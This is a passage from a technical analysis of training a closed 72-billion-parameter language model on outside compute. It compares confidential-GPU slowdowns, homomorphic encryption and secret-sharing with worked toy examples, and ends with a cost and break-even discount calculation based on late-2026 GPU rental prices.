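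The slower calculation inside each site matters much more. Without protection, a round takes about 76 minutes, of which 67 are spent computing. If protection makes each step take 13% longer and the copies in and out take 41 seconds, the round takes 86 minutes. With Llama 3.3 70B's slowdown factor of 1.27, it takes 95 minutes. The whole run would then take 12 to 24% longer, and the developer would have to pay for the extra GPU time.

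The estimate would be different if the servers synchronised after every step, even over a fast network. For example, the developer could put the same 64 GPUs in one building, as eight protected servers joined by 50 GB/s links, with all eight exchanging a 72 GB update after each step. A step takes 40 seconds if each server handles as much text per step as a site in the example run, or 5 seconds if the developer divides that amount of text among the eight servers.

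| Arrangement | Computing between synchronisations | Sending the update | Encrypted copies out and back | Time added by the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run | 4,000 s | 576 s | 14 to 41 s | 0.3 to 0.9% |
| One building, long steps | 40 s | 1.4 s | 14 to 41 s | 35 to 99% |
| One building, short steps | 5 s | 1.4 s | 14 to 41 s | 220 to 640% |

These figures assume that each server's update leaves through one GPU. If all eight GPUs share the work, the copies add 4 to 12% with long steps and 28 to 80% with short ones. Ordinary clusters tend to send gradients at 16 or 32 bits per number, which would double or quadruple the copying time. Large clusters aim for short steps, so blocking the direct path slows them the most.

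Internet training avoids this problem because the sites synchronise rarely and the encrypted path is 28 to 80 times faster than the example run's internet connection. Smaller updates, such as the 2 GB ones in Covenant-72B, would each leave the GPU in less than a second.

A pipeline-parallel run sends data much more often, but here too the internet link is the slowest part. In Snewin's example, the 67 MB of activations for one passage would take about half a second to cross a 1 Gbit/s link, and copying them out of one GPU and into the next would add only 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. Shrinking the activations a hundredfold, as Pluralis does, would leave messages of less than 1 MB. At that size, the fixed delay per transfer starts to matter. Phala puts it at roughly 330 microseconds, which is still small next to the 5 milliseconds the link would take.

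### Generating samples on protected machines

A developer that sends out only the sample generation for reinforcement learning needs the slowdown figures for inference. These vary widely because they depend more on the software than on the chip. After producing each token, the GPU passes the result back to the CPU. Inference programs normally start the next token during this small copy, but in protected mode the copy can delay the next token and leave the GPU idle.

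Asad and Grunseid found that an unmodified program on a single B200 lost 34 to 39% of its throughput, while a revised version that hands the copy to a separate thread lost less than 1%. On eight GPUs, a well-configured mixture-of-experts model lost about 3%. Verma and Drean also found that programs adapted for protected GPUs could lose as little as 1%. The standard version of vLLM, which is widely used, took at least 30% longer per token, and more than twice as long when handling one request at a time.

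In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026), who both work for Phala, report a throughput loss of 13 to 27% on Blackwell GPUs. They too attribute the loss to the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Phala found that changing one scheduling setting recovered more than half of the loss for one model. Sample generation suits protected hardware fairly well because the developer can choose the software and give each machine many problems at once.

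Outside machines also have to load new weights repeatedly as training continues. Phala needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model into a protected GPU with the usual loader, and 8.4 seconds after rewriting the loader to use several encrypted channels at once. The example run's weights take 19 minutes to download at 1 Gbit/s for each refresh. A slow loader could add minutes to that, while a fast one would add little.

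### Measuring the slowdown before a run

Since the published results differ so much, the developer should time its own training program on one protected server before approving eight. This is harder than usual because NVIDIA disables its detailed performance counters in protected mode, since an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A development mode restores them, but a machine in that mode fails attestation, so the developer can use it only with dummy data.

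Programs that ran earlier can also distort the results. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% slowdown on a workload that really slows down by 2%, because a previous program had left the GPU in a bad state. They now restart the machine before every measurement.

A short test won't reveal faults that appear only after weeks of training. In the eight-GPU mode for H100s and H200s, the August 2025 software could not change encryption keys during a run. Each transfer between the CPU and GPU uses a number that must never repeat with the same key, and a program crashes when these numbers run out. NVIDIA advised restarting the virtual machine before then. A site would then have to pass attestation again, reload the model and resume from a checkpoint.

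## Training on encrypted or secret-shared data

The security of protected chips depends on their makers, and the 2025 attacks showed that an owner with a cheap circuit board can defeat some of them. Cryptography can instead let a contributor's machine calculate on numbers that its owner can't read. With *fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE), a site works on encrypted data and returns an encrypted result that only the developer can decrypt. With *secure multiparty computation* (MPC), several sites each hold a random-looking piece of the data and calculate together. Both work for small models, but the example run would take centuries with either one.

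### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

Arithmetic on ordinary ciphertext gives nonsense. FHE hides a number in a form that survives addition and multiplication. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, use a scheme whose core fits in one line. A toy version hides a number m as a pair (a, b), where

b = a × s + 100 × m + e

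Here s is the secret key, a is a random number that anyone may see, and e is a small random error called *noise*. Someone who knows s subtracts a × s from b, divides by 100 and rounds. Without the noise, anyone who knew one hidden number could solve for s.

Suppose the developer's key is 123.

| Number | a | Noise | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 2 | 5,837 |
| 4 | 20 | −1 | 2,859 |

To add the two numbers, the site adds the pairs position by position and gets (65, 8,696). The developer computes 8,696 − 65 × 123 = 701 and divides by 100 to get 7.01, which rounds to 7.

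To multiply them, the site expands (5,837 − 45s) × (2,859 − 20s), treating s as an unknown. This gives 16,687,983 − 245,395s + 900s², and the site sends back the three coefficients. The developer substitutes s = 123 and gets 120,498. Both original numbers carried a factor of 100, so the developer divides by 10,000 and gets 12.05, rounded.

The product has three parts instead of two, and would grow with each further multiplication. The developer therefore supplies an *evaluation key*, which lets the site turn the three parts back into a pair without learning s. This step, *key switching*, takes up most of the computing time in CKKS, the version of FHE that most machine-learning work uses. CKKS typically replaces the single numbers above with polynomials of 65,536 terms (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *WHET*). One ciphertext can then hold 32,768 values, and a single operation acts on all of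 them.

### Noise and refreshing

In the toy sum, the two errors partly cancelled and left an error of 1. In the product, they grew to 498 on a scale of 10,000, because each error was multiplied by the other hidden number. In a long enough calculation, the error would grow too large for the answer to be recovered.

A ciphertext also allows only a limited number of multiplications. The site keeps all its numbers below a limit, the *modulus*, and anything larger wraps round to zero like a car's mileage counter. Suppose the limit starts at 1,000,000. After the multiplication, the site divides everything by 100 to return to the old scale, which also shrinks the limit to 10,000. The ciphertext now hides about 1,205, which stands for 12.05. If the site multiplies it by the encrypted 3, the result is 1,205 × 302 = 363,910, which wraps round to 3,910, and the developer reads 0.39 instead of 36.

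Cryptographers say that each multiplication uses up a *level*. Practical ciphertexts start with a modulus about 1,400 binary digits long and stop being usable at about 50. To continue, the site has to refresh the ciphertext without decrypting it, which is called *bootstrapping*. Kim and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The site raises the limit again. In the toy example, the ciphertext would then decrypt to 1,205 plus some unknown multiple of 10,000.
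2. It rearranges the hidden values so that it can work on each term of the polynomial separately.
3. It removes the unwanted multiple by calculating the remainder after division by 10,000. Since it can only add and multiply, it uses an approximate formula.
4. It puts the values back in their original arrangement.

These steps also use up levels. In *ReBoot*, Pirillo and Colombo (2025) gave the ciphertexts for their smallest network 24 levels, 16 for the refresh and 8 for training.

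In most FHE schemes a refresh also reduces the noise, but in CKKS it only restores the levels. Pirillo and Colombo found that the precision of their encrypted weights dropped sharply at the first refresh and then held steady, so the network still learned as well as an unencrypted one.

### Why training is harder than running a model

A finished model only processes its input from the first layer to the last. Training also sends an error signal back through every layer, so the chain of multiplications is much longer and the site must refresh the encrypted data more often. Pirillo and Colombo shortened the chain by training each layer with its own small classifier, so that no error signal crosses between layers. They tested this only on networks with up to three hidden layers.

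In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the Llama3-8B language model on encrypted questions, taking 43 seconds to read a prompt before producing the first token. The server held the weights unencrypted, so multiplying encrypted data by them didn't need key switching, and the weights stayed the same. A contributor training a closed model would have to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted activations and then update the encrypted weights at every step.

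Leaving the weights unencrypted also saves memory. Llama3-8B would need 112 TB when encoded for FHE, and Jayashankar and colleagues compressed this about a hundredfold by exploiting patterns in how the weights are encoded. Encrypted weights look random, so this compression presumably wouldn't work on them. At the largest ciphertext size that Kim and colleagues give, the example run's 72 billion weights would take up about 55 TB, while the eight B200s at a site have about 1.5 TB of memory in total.

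FHE can only add and multiply, but language models also use functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities using exponentials and division. A site has to replace each of these functions with a polynomial that is accurate only over a limited range. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) replaces softmax with a simpler function, the Gaussian kernel, and *Felid* (2026) adds an alternative that avoids exponentials. The AdamW optimiser is also a problem because it divides by a square root for every weight, so Pirillo and Colombo used momentum instead, which needs only addition and multiplication. A developer would therefore have to change both the model and the training method to train under FHE.

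### The largest encrypted training results

The fastest complete run comes from Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*. Mihara, an independent researcher, trained a 6,832-parameter network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set, with the images reduced to 196 pixels. An RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, made ten passes over 4,800 images in about 49 minutes, refreshing ciphertexts 4,000 times. The network classified 90.35% of the test images correctly, against 90.41% for the same network trained without encryption. Mihara used only one set of starting weights, but the close match suggests that encryption did little harm to the learning.

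The useful speed follows from the rule of six operations per parameter per example:

6 × 6,832 × 48,000 ÷ 2,967 ≈ 660,000 operations per second

Frery and colleagues put the speed of ordinary matrix multiplication on an RTX 4060 laptop card, a much weaker GPU than the one used for the encrypted run, at about 3.2 trillion operations per second. The encrypted run was roughly five million times slower. The comparison is rough because a network this small would not keep a GPU fully busy even without encryption.

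Other results involve larger models, but they either stop early or encrypt less.

| Work | Model | What was encrypted | What was run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihara | 6,832 parameters | weights, data and gradients | ten passes over 4,800 images; 49 minutes on a GPU |
| Mihara | about 25,600 parameters | weights, data and gradients | one pass over 1,008 images; 50 minutes on a CPU; 75.8% accuracy |
| Pirillo and Colombo | over 35,000 weights | weights, data and gradients | speed and memory tests, using up to 214 GB; accuracy from unencrypted runs |
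| Frery and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, about 1 billion parameters | text, activations and gradients | one fine-tuning step on 16 tokens; 58 minutes on a laptop GPU |

The last row is the largest by far, but its method does not hide the original model weights, which a closed developer would need to protect. Frery and colleagues, who work for the encryption company Zama, fine-tuned a public model on private text using LoRA. The server multiplied the original weights, which it knew, by encrypted activations. After each multiplication, the client decrypted the result, applied the small private matrices and the non-linear functions, and encrypted the output for the next multiplication, so the server never needed to refresh a ciphertext.

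Even so, the step ran at about 28 million useful operations per second, more than 100,000 times slower than plain matrix multiplication on the same card. Frery and colleagues consider fully encrypted training currently too computationally demanding for large language models. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* and *Felid* also cover only fine-tuning with LoRA.

### Scaling up to the example run

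At Mihara's speed, the example run's 4.8 × 10²³ operations would take 64 GPUs about 350 million years. That estimate is too high, because a small network leaves much of each ciphertext unused. In Pirillo and Colombo's tests, a training step took 198 seconds with one hidden unit and 190 seconds with 32.

A more generous estimate counts only the refreshes and assumes that every ciphertext is full. It also assumes a model with 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192 (as in LLaMA-2-70B), 204,800 tokens per step, and one refresh per layer in each direction.

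- The 72 billion weights fill 2.2 million ciphertexts.
- The activations come to 204,800 × 8,192 × 80 = 134 billion numbers, or 4.1 million ciphertexts.
- The gradients on the way back fill another 4.1 million.

Each step would need about 10.4 million refreshes. A site that has to process 138 billion tokens would take about 670,000 steps.

| Time per refresh | Measured or claimed by | Refreshing per step | Refreshing for the whole run |
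|---|---|---|---|
| 473 milliseconds | Mihara, one RTX 4090 | 57 days | 104,000 years |
| 7.5 milliseconds | Jayashankar and colleagues, GPUs | 22 hours | 1,700 years |
| 1 millisecond | Kim and colleagues, a proposed chip | 2.9 hours | 220 years |

Even with the work divided among eight of the proposed chips per site, refreshing would take nearly 30 years, not counting the time needed for matrix multiplication.

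The developer could avoid bootstrapping by having the sites send back ciphertexts that need refreshing, then decrypting and re-encrypting them itself. Mihara also tested this on a network with 25,450 parameters. Each step took only 0.17 seconds on the GPU, but about 9 seconds in total with the developer's work and the transfers. In the example run, the encrypted weights would total about 1.8 TB even with the smallest usable ciphertexts, and sending them over a 1 Gbit/s link would take four hours.

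#### Special chips

Several research groups have designed chips dedicated to FHE. Kim and colleagues say theirs is the first design to refresh a ciphertext in under a millisecond. They report times of 33 to 239 milliseconds for running image-recognition networks on encrypted pictures, compared with 301 to 1,447 seconds for an earlier program on a single CPU thread. This is a speed-up of several thousand times, but only relative to one thread of an ordinary processor.

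The chips' advantage over well-programmed GPUs is much smaller. Jayashankar and colleagues matched one of the earlier chip designs with ordinary NVIDIA GPUs and came within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest design they compared. They also consider the chips impractical to produce widely for now, because the chips need the most advanced manufacturing. Neither team timed training. If a chip sped up Mihara's whole calculation about 470-fold, as much as the fastest design speeds up his refreshes, training would still be some 10,000 times slower than without encryption.

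### Multiplying numbers that nobody holds

Secure multiparty computation avoids most of this arithmetic but requires far more communication. It usually relies on *secret sharing*. To share the number 6 between two sites, the developer picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 81, and gives it to site A. Site B gets 25, because 81 + 25 = 106 and both sites keep only the last two digits. Neither site can learn anything about the 6 from its own share.

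The sites can add two shared numbers without communicating, because each site adds its own shares. To multiply, they use a *Beaver triple*, which *SecureRouter* (2026) describes as the standard approach. Before the calculation starts, a *dealer* prepares two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, and gives each site a share of each.

Suppose the sites need to multiply a weight, x = 6, by an activation, y = 7, and the dealer has chosen a = 9, b = 5 and c = 45.

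| | x | y | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A's share | 81 | 40 | 30 | 62 | 17 |
| Site B's share | 25 | 67 | 79 | 43 | 28 |
| Real value | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 45 |

1. Each site subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. Site A gets 51 and 78, and site B gets 46 and 24.
2. They send each other these results and add them up. Both now know that x − a = 97, which is the same as −3, and that y − b = 2. Since a and b are random, these masked differences don't give away x or y.
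3. Each site computes its share of c, minus 3 times its share of b, plus 2 times its share of a. Site A also adds (−3) × 2 = −6. Site A ends with 85 and site B with 57.

The shares add up to 142, whose last two digits are 42, or 6 × 7. Neither site has held the 6, the 7 or the 42. The method works the same way when x and y are matrices, and the sites then exchange one masked number for each entry of the two matrices. Real systems use 64-bit numbers instead of two-digit numbers.

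### Published results for transformers

Nobody seems to have trained a large language model from scratch this way. The clearest published measurements come from *PriFFT* (2025), which gives the traffic for fine-tuning BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters. The protocol has two versions. The times below are for sending this data over one of the example run's 1 Gbit/s links and exclude computation time.

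| Task | Traffic, heavier version | Sending time | Traffic, lighter version | Sending time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 383.74 GB | 51 minutes | 70.11 GB | 9 minutes |
| CoLA (grammatical correctness) | 48.70 GB | 6.5 minutes | 8.90 GB | 1.2 minutes |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 20.80 GB | 2.8 minutes | 3.80 GB | 30 seconds |
| RTE (logical inference) | 14.05 GB | 1.9 minutes | 2.57 GB | 21 seconds |

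These amounts are manageable, but the example run's model is about 650 times the size of BERT-base, and the four tasks contain a tiny amount of text compared with 1.1 trillion tokens. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) applies MPC to prompt tuning, which trains only a short set of extra inputs and leaves the model unchanged.

### The example run with shared weights

Assume that the example run's eight sites form four pairs, and that each pair shares the whole model. At every step, the two sites in a pair have to exchange the masked weights. At 64 bits each, these come to

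72 billion × 8 bytes = 576 GB

which takes about 77 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, if each link can send and receive at full speed simultaneously. The same step takes 40 seconds in the ordinary run.

The sites can't save time by exchanging the masked weights once and reusing the mask, because the difference between two exchanges would then be exactly the change in the weights. Each site could read every update, and anyone who also knew the starting weights would have the model.

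The masked activations are larger still. With 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, even one masked vector per layer takes 5.2 MB for each token. In a step with 204,800 tokens, the forward pass alone would send over 1 TB, which would take 2.4 hours. A larger batch would spread the weight traffic over more text, but the activation traffic per token would stay the same. Each pair would have to process about 275 billion tokens. Sending the activations would take more than 350 years, and sending the weights would add almost 200 more.

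DiLoCo can't help here, because two sites that share a model must communicate at every layer of every step. With 10 exchanges per layer in each direction and 50 milliseconds per exchange, waiting for messages to travel between the sites would take 80 seconds per step, twice the ordinary step time, even with unlimited bandwidth.

#### What better protocols save

Adding a third site can remove the traffic for the weights. In *replicated sharing*, the developer splits each number into three parts and gives each site a different pair of them. To multiply two matrices, each site computes with the parts it has and sends a neighbour one number for each entry of the result, without sending the weights. That would save the 576 GB per step, but the results are about as large as the activations, so the larger part of the traffic remains.

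*Function secret sharing* cuts the number of exchanges between sites for comparisons, exponentials and other non-linear functions. A dealer gives each site half of a key that describes the function. The sites reveal the masked input once, and each evaluates its half of the key alone to get a share of the answer. *PriFFT* uses the technique for fine-tuning, and *FuseFSS* (2026) uses it to run finished models on GPUs. The dealer must prepare new keys before every use, so part of the work moves to an earlier stage.

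Leaving the original weights unchanged, as LoRA fine-tuning does, saves the most traffic. Two sites could exchange the masked weights once, in 77 minutes, and reuse them throughout the job. Exchanging the activations for a million tokens of text would take at least another 12 hours, and several times that if every part of each layer is counted. A few days of traffic is slow but feasible, so MPC might work for a short fine-tuning job on a closed model, although nobody seems to have tried it at 72 billion parameters.

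#### The extra calculation

Each site has to multiply whole matrices, because its shares are as large as the originals. In the protocol with two sites, each site does at least two matrix multiplications for every one in ordinary training. The sites also have to use integer arithmetic, which Frery and colleagues found about four times slower than ordinary GPU arithmetic. On these figures, each site does roughly eight times the work of training the model without secret sharing, and the two together do roughly sixteen times.

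The developer could hold one of the two shares itself, which would keep the weights safe from any outside site. But its own GPUs would have to do eight times the work of training the model without secret sharing.

Acting only as the dealer would not help the developer either, because the dealer has to multiply random matrices as large as the real ones at every step. A developer with enough GPUs for that could train the model alone. The sites could produce the triples among themselves with extra cryptography, which adds traffic, or hire an independent dealer.

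### Keys, collusion and what stays visible

| | FHE | Two sites and a dealer | Three sites, replicated sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights | whoever holds the secret key | both sites together, or one site with the dealer | any two sites together |
| What secrecy depends on | a mathematical problem staying hard, and the developer guarding its key | the sites and the dealer not cooperating | the sites not cooperating |
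| What outsiders see | architecture, matrix shapes, batch sizes, timing | the same | the same |

With FHE, the developer creates the secret key, encrypts the starting weights and the training text, and decrypts the finished model. The contributors receive only the evaluation keys, which Jayashankar and colleagues put at 10 to 50 GB for machine-learning programs. These take at most seven minutes to download. Even if all eight sites pooled everything they had, they couldn't read the weights. But a stolen secret key would decrypt every ciphertext a site had saved, including those from months earlier.

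The strength of the encryption depends on settings that researchers sometimes relax for speed. The usual standard is 128 bits, at which the best known attack needs about 2¹²⁸ operations. Pirillo and Colombo point out that two earlier teams used 80 bits or less. At 80 bits, an attack needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, only two and a half times as many as the Covenant-72B training run, although the two kinds of operation differ. Pirillo and Colombo aimed for 128 bits themselves, but Mihara estimates that their published program reaches only about 121. An attack at 121 bits needs about a hundredth as many operations as one at 128, but that is still far too many to be practical.

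MPC keeps the weights secret only if the sites holding the shares do not combine them. If one owner controls both sites in a pair, it can read the weights from the first step. The two sites therefore need separate owners, staff and governments, and placing them in different countries makes the links between them longer. The dealer must also be independent, because it knows the random masks. If it learned the masked differences from one site, it could add the masks back and recover the weights.

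Most of these protocols also assume that everyone follows the instructions while trying to learn what they can. *PriFFT* proves its security only under this assumption, and Mihara makes the same one for FHE. With FHE, a site that returned made-up results would learn nothing about the weights but could ruin the model. The developer can decrypt an update and test whether it improves the model, as the open runs do, though this uses some of the developer's own computing time. In an MPC protocol, a dishonest site can corrupt the result by changing its share, and the other sites may not notice. *FuseFSS* mentions a system, SHARK, that protects against such cheating, but SHARK is for running models, not training them.

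Neither method hides the design of the model. Mihara's scheme hides the training text, labels, gradients and weights, but the contributor knows the number of layers and their sizes, the batch schedule, the optimiser settings and the order of the calculations. The contributor can also see how long each step takes and the number of ciphertexts. A developer whose main secret is its training recipe would therefore gain little from either method.

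## Working out whether outside compute is still cheaper

Protected GPUs train perhaps 10 to 30% more slowly than ordinary ones, which a developer could accept if the machines were cheap enough. Checking, vetting and infrequent synchronisation add further costs, and outside compute is cheaper only if the saving on each GPU-hour covers them all.

### What a GPU-hour costs in late 2026

The H100 is the easiest chip to compare because almost every provider rents it. Most of the prices below come from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the company updated after checking providers' price lists on 10 October 2026. Runpod's November rates come from its own *GPU Cloud Pricing*. The Akash range comes from Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), which Akash published. All are on-demand prices, which require no commitment.

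| Seller | Type | Price per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | marketplace | from $1.68 |
| Akash | marketplace | $2.04 to $3.16 |
| Runpod Community Cloud | community hosts | $2.69 |
| Lambda | smaller cloud | $3.99 |
| Runpod Secure Cloud | smaller cloud | $4.39 |
| Nebius | smaller cloud | $4.50 |
| CoreWeave | smaller cloud | $6.16 |
| Amazon | large cloud | $6.88 |
| Microsoft Azure | large cloud | $6.98 for a single GPU, $12.29 in a server of eight |
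| Oracle | large cloud | $10.00 |
| Google | large cloud | $11.06 |

Confidential mode costs little or nothing extra at the two large clouds that publish a price for it. CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5* lists Azure's protected H100 at $6.98 an hour in one US region, and its *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* lists the ordinary version at the same price there. Google adds about 98 cents per H100-hour, plus small charges for processor cores and memory, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*. Together these charges come to $1.10 an hour on Google's single-GPU machine, about 10% of the $10.92 that Holori's *GCP a3-highgpu-1g Price* listed for the ordinary machine in April.

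Google Cloud (*From clicks to clusters*) and Microsoft (*NCCads H100 v5 series*) both sell these protected machines with one GPU each. A site in the example run needs eight GPUs in one protected server, and the developer would have to ask for a quote for that.

The example run uses B200s, which cost more to rent than H100s. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that B200 rents rose 120% between January and October, compared with 35% for H100s. Runpod charged $7.99 per B200-hour in November, up from $5.89 in July. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour.

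### What marketplace prices leave out

The lowest price on a marketplace is usually for one machine, which someone else may rent first. Vast.ai's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026) explains that the site's "from" price is the cheapest current offer and the median is the typical price. The $1.68 offer came from a host that Vast.ai had not verified. Advertised prices can also be higher than what renters pay. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median of $3.53 for advertised H100s, while an index of transactions at smaller clouds was $2.74.

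The cheapest offers are often for a different product. Some are interruptible, so the owner can take the machine back at short notice. Others are for the PCIe version of the H100, which suits single-card jobs. Training across eight GPUs needs the SXM version, which has faster links. Runpod's Community Cloud rents the PCIe version for $1.99 and the SXM version for $2.69.

Storage adds little to the cost. A site would need about 700 GB to store the example run's weights and its share of the text, which would cost $70 a month at Runpod's rate. Network traffic could cost more. Each site would send out about 480 TB of updates over the whole run, which would cost $24,000 at a host that charged 5 cents per gigabyte.

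Marketplace prices also leave out the developer's own work, including checking who owns the machine, inspecting it, and managing the keys.

### A formula for the total cost

The cost of an outside run is

price × GPU-hours × e × s × r + fixed costs + expected cost of a leak

- *GPU-hours* is what an ordinary run in one data centre would need.
- *e* is the extra computation that makes up for rare synchronisation.
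- *s* is the slowdown from confidential computing.
- *r* is the repeated work for checking results. It is 1 if the developer repeats nothing and 2 if it has every calculation done twice.

If each site processes 204,800 tokens in a 40-second step, as in the earlier estimates, the whole example run needs about 480,000 GPU-hours, or 310 days on 64 B200s. At Runpod's $7.99 per GPU-hour, this costs $3.8 million. A well-tuned data centre might need fewer hours, which would make the fixed costs a larger share of the total.

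### How much efficiency extra sites cost

A run across several sites can end with a slightly worse model than ordinary training on the same text, so the developer has to train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like cutting compute by a factor of 1.5.

The estimate is based on a Google team's experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They divided the same amount of text among one, two, four or eight copies of each model, which synchronised every 30 steps, and tuned the settings for each combination. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with up to four copies. The table compares the final loss with that of ordinary training, and a minus sign means the copies did better.

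| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

These differences look tiny, but loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even a small gap is expensive to close. Epoch AI doesn't set out its calculation, but the published fits allow a check:

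1. In ordinary training, Charles and colleagues found that loss falls in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters.
2. They gave each model 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with N². Loss therefore falls in proportion to compute^−0.0477.
3. If eight copies end with a loss R times that of ordinary training, closing the gap takes about R²¹ times the compute.

For the 335-million-parameter model, R is 1.0205 and the factor is 1.5, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The factor is 2.2 for the smallest model and 1.25 for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Four copies of the 10-billion-parameter model lose just 6%.

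The penalty shrinks as models grow, so 1.5 is probably too high for eight copies of a 72-billion-parameter model. But Charles and colleagues did not test eight copies of any model larger than 2.4 billion parameters. The example run also synchronises every 100 steps instead of every 30, and longer gaps raised loss somewhat, though less for larger models. It also rounds its updates to 8 bits. A cautious developer would plan with 1.5 and treat 1.25 as a plausible better case.

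Epoch AI also extends the estimate to 10,000 sites and gets a loss factor of 6. Going from one site to eight is three doublings, so a total loss factor of 1.5 means each doubling raises the loss by about 14%. Reaching 10,000 sites takes a little over 13 doublings, which compounds to about 6. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results gives nearly 9. Both figures are extrapolated to more than a thousand times the largest number of copies tested, and neither allows for the penalty shrinking as models grow.

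### The break-even discount

Leaving aside the fixed costs and the risk of a leak, outside compute breaks even when its price is 1/(e × s × r) of the price in a data centre. With e = 1.5, s = 1.13 and no repeated work, that is

1 ÷ (1.5 × 1.13) = 0.59

so the outside machines must be 41% cheaper. With e = 6, they must be 85% cheaper.

This calculation assumes that the developer would use the same type of chip either way, that its own data centre is trustworthy enough not to need confidential mode, and that sites never wait for updates to arrive. In the example run they do wait, so a protected round takes 86 minutes instead of the 67 that an ordinary site would spend computing. Epoch AI describes a refinement, Streaming DiLoCo, that synchronises part of the model at a time while training continues, which could avoid most of the wait.

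| Case | e | s | r | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller loss from rare synchronisation | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1 | 29% |
| Developer would use confidential mode anyway | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Base case | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1 | 41% |
| Developer repeats a tenth of the work | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 46% |
| Slowdown measured on Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 1.27 | 1 | 48% |
| Base case, with sites waiting for updates | 1.5 | 1.29 | 1 | 48% |
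| Two sites do every calculation | 1.5 | 1.13 | 2 | 71% |
| 10,000 sites | 6 | 1.13 | 1 | 85% |

With attestation, the developer should have to repeat little of the work, because it already knows which program each machine is running. Without attestation, the developer would have to repeat more or rely on tests that take less compute, such as checking whether an update lowers the loss.

The market may or may not offer a 41% discount, depending on what the developer would otherwise pay. The next table compares Runpod's Community Cloud price of $2.69 with several alternatives for the same chip.

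| Alternative | Price | Saving at $2.69 | Above 41%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, on demand | $11.06 | 76% | yes |
| Amazon, on demand | $6.88 | 61% | yes |
| CoreWeave, on demand | $6.16 | 56% | yes |
| Runpod Secure Cloud | $4.39 | 39% | no |
| Lambda, on demand | $3.99 | 33% | no |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | none, 14% dearer | no |

The Runpod row is the fairest comparison because the company and the chip are the same. Its discount is slightly too small to break even, even before counting fixed costs.

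A developer planning a run of ten months or more would probably sign a contract. The last row uses the $2.35 contract rate reported in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Rents have risen since March, so a new contract would cost more, but community hosts have presumably raised their prices too. Few developers would pay the largest clouds' on-demand rates for a year, so a comparison with those rates tends to overstate the savings from outside compute.

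Only the cheapest offer, set against the most expensive alternative, reaches the 85% needed for 10,000 sites. Vast.ai's $1.68 is 86% below Azure's $12.29.

Renting protected machines from a large cloud provider brings no discount. Spreading a run over eight Azure sites at $6.98 per GPU-hour would cost about 70% more than an ordinary run at the same hourly price.

### Fixed costs and the number of sites

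Vetting and inspection costs rise with the number of sites, while key management costs about the same for eight sites as for 30. We guess that vetting and inspecting cost $25,000 per site, and that the two engineers who run the key broker and test each software image cost $400,000 in total. The next table adds these costs to the example run's $3.8 million and assumes 14% extra computation per doubling.

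| Sites | e | Fixed costs | Discount needed without fixed costs | With fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | $0.6 million | 41% | 50% |
| 30 | 1.9 | $1.15 million | 54% | 68% |
| 100 | 2.5 | $2.9 million | 64% | 91% |

Vetting alone would cost $250 million with 10,000 sites, so a run using that many would have to skip it. Fixed costs matter less when a run uses more GPU-hours. With the same 100 sites but ten times as many GPU-hours, they would add only about 3 percentage points to the discount needed.

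Extra computation also takes time. With 1.5 × 1.13 times the original computation, the example run would take about 17 months on its 64 GPUs. To finish within the original 310 days, the developer would need about 45 more GPUs, which might mean adding sites.

### Losing the cheapest hardware

Developers who need attestation can't use gaming cards, which are some of the cheapest hardware. Runpod rents an RTX 3090, an older gaming card, for 50 cents an hour and an RTX 4090 for 89 cents. For now, they can't use AMD's server GPUs either. In the price index *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)*, the listing with the lowest price per gigabyte of memory on 3 December 2026, out of 82, was an AMD MI300X with 192 GB, at 50 cents an hour.

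Gaming cards matter most when their owners would otherwise leave them switched off. An RTX 4090 draws about 450 watts, or about 8 cents of electricity an hour at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. A volunteer could therefore lend the card for less than a tenth of its rental price without losing money. That price would meet even the 85% threshold, although a 72-billion-parameter model would have to be split across several cards in a pipeline to fit.

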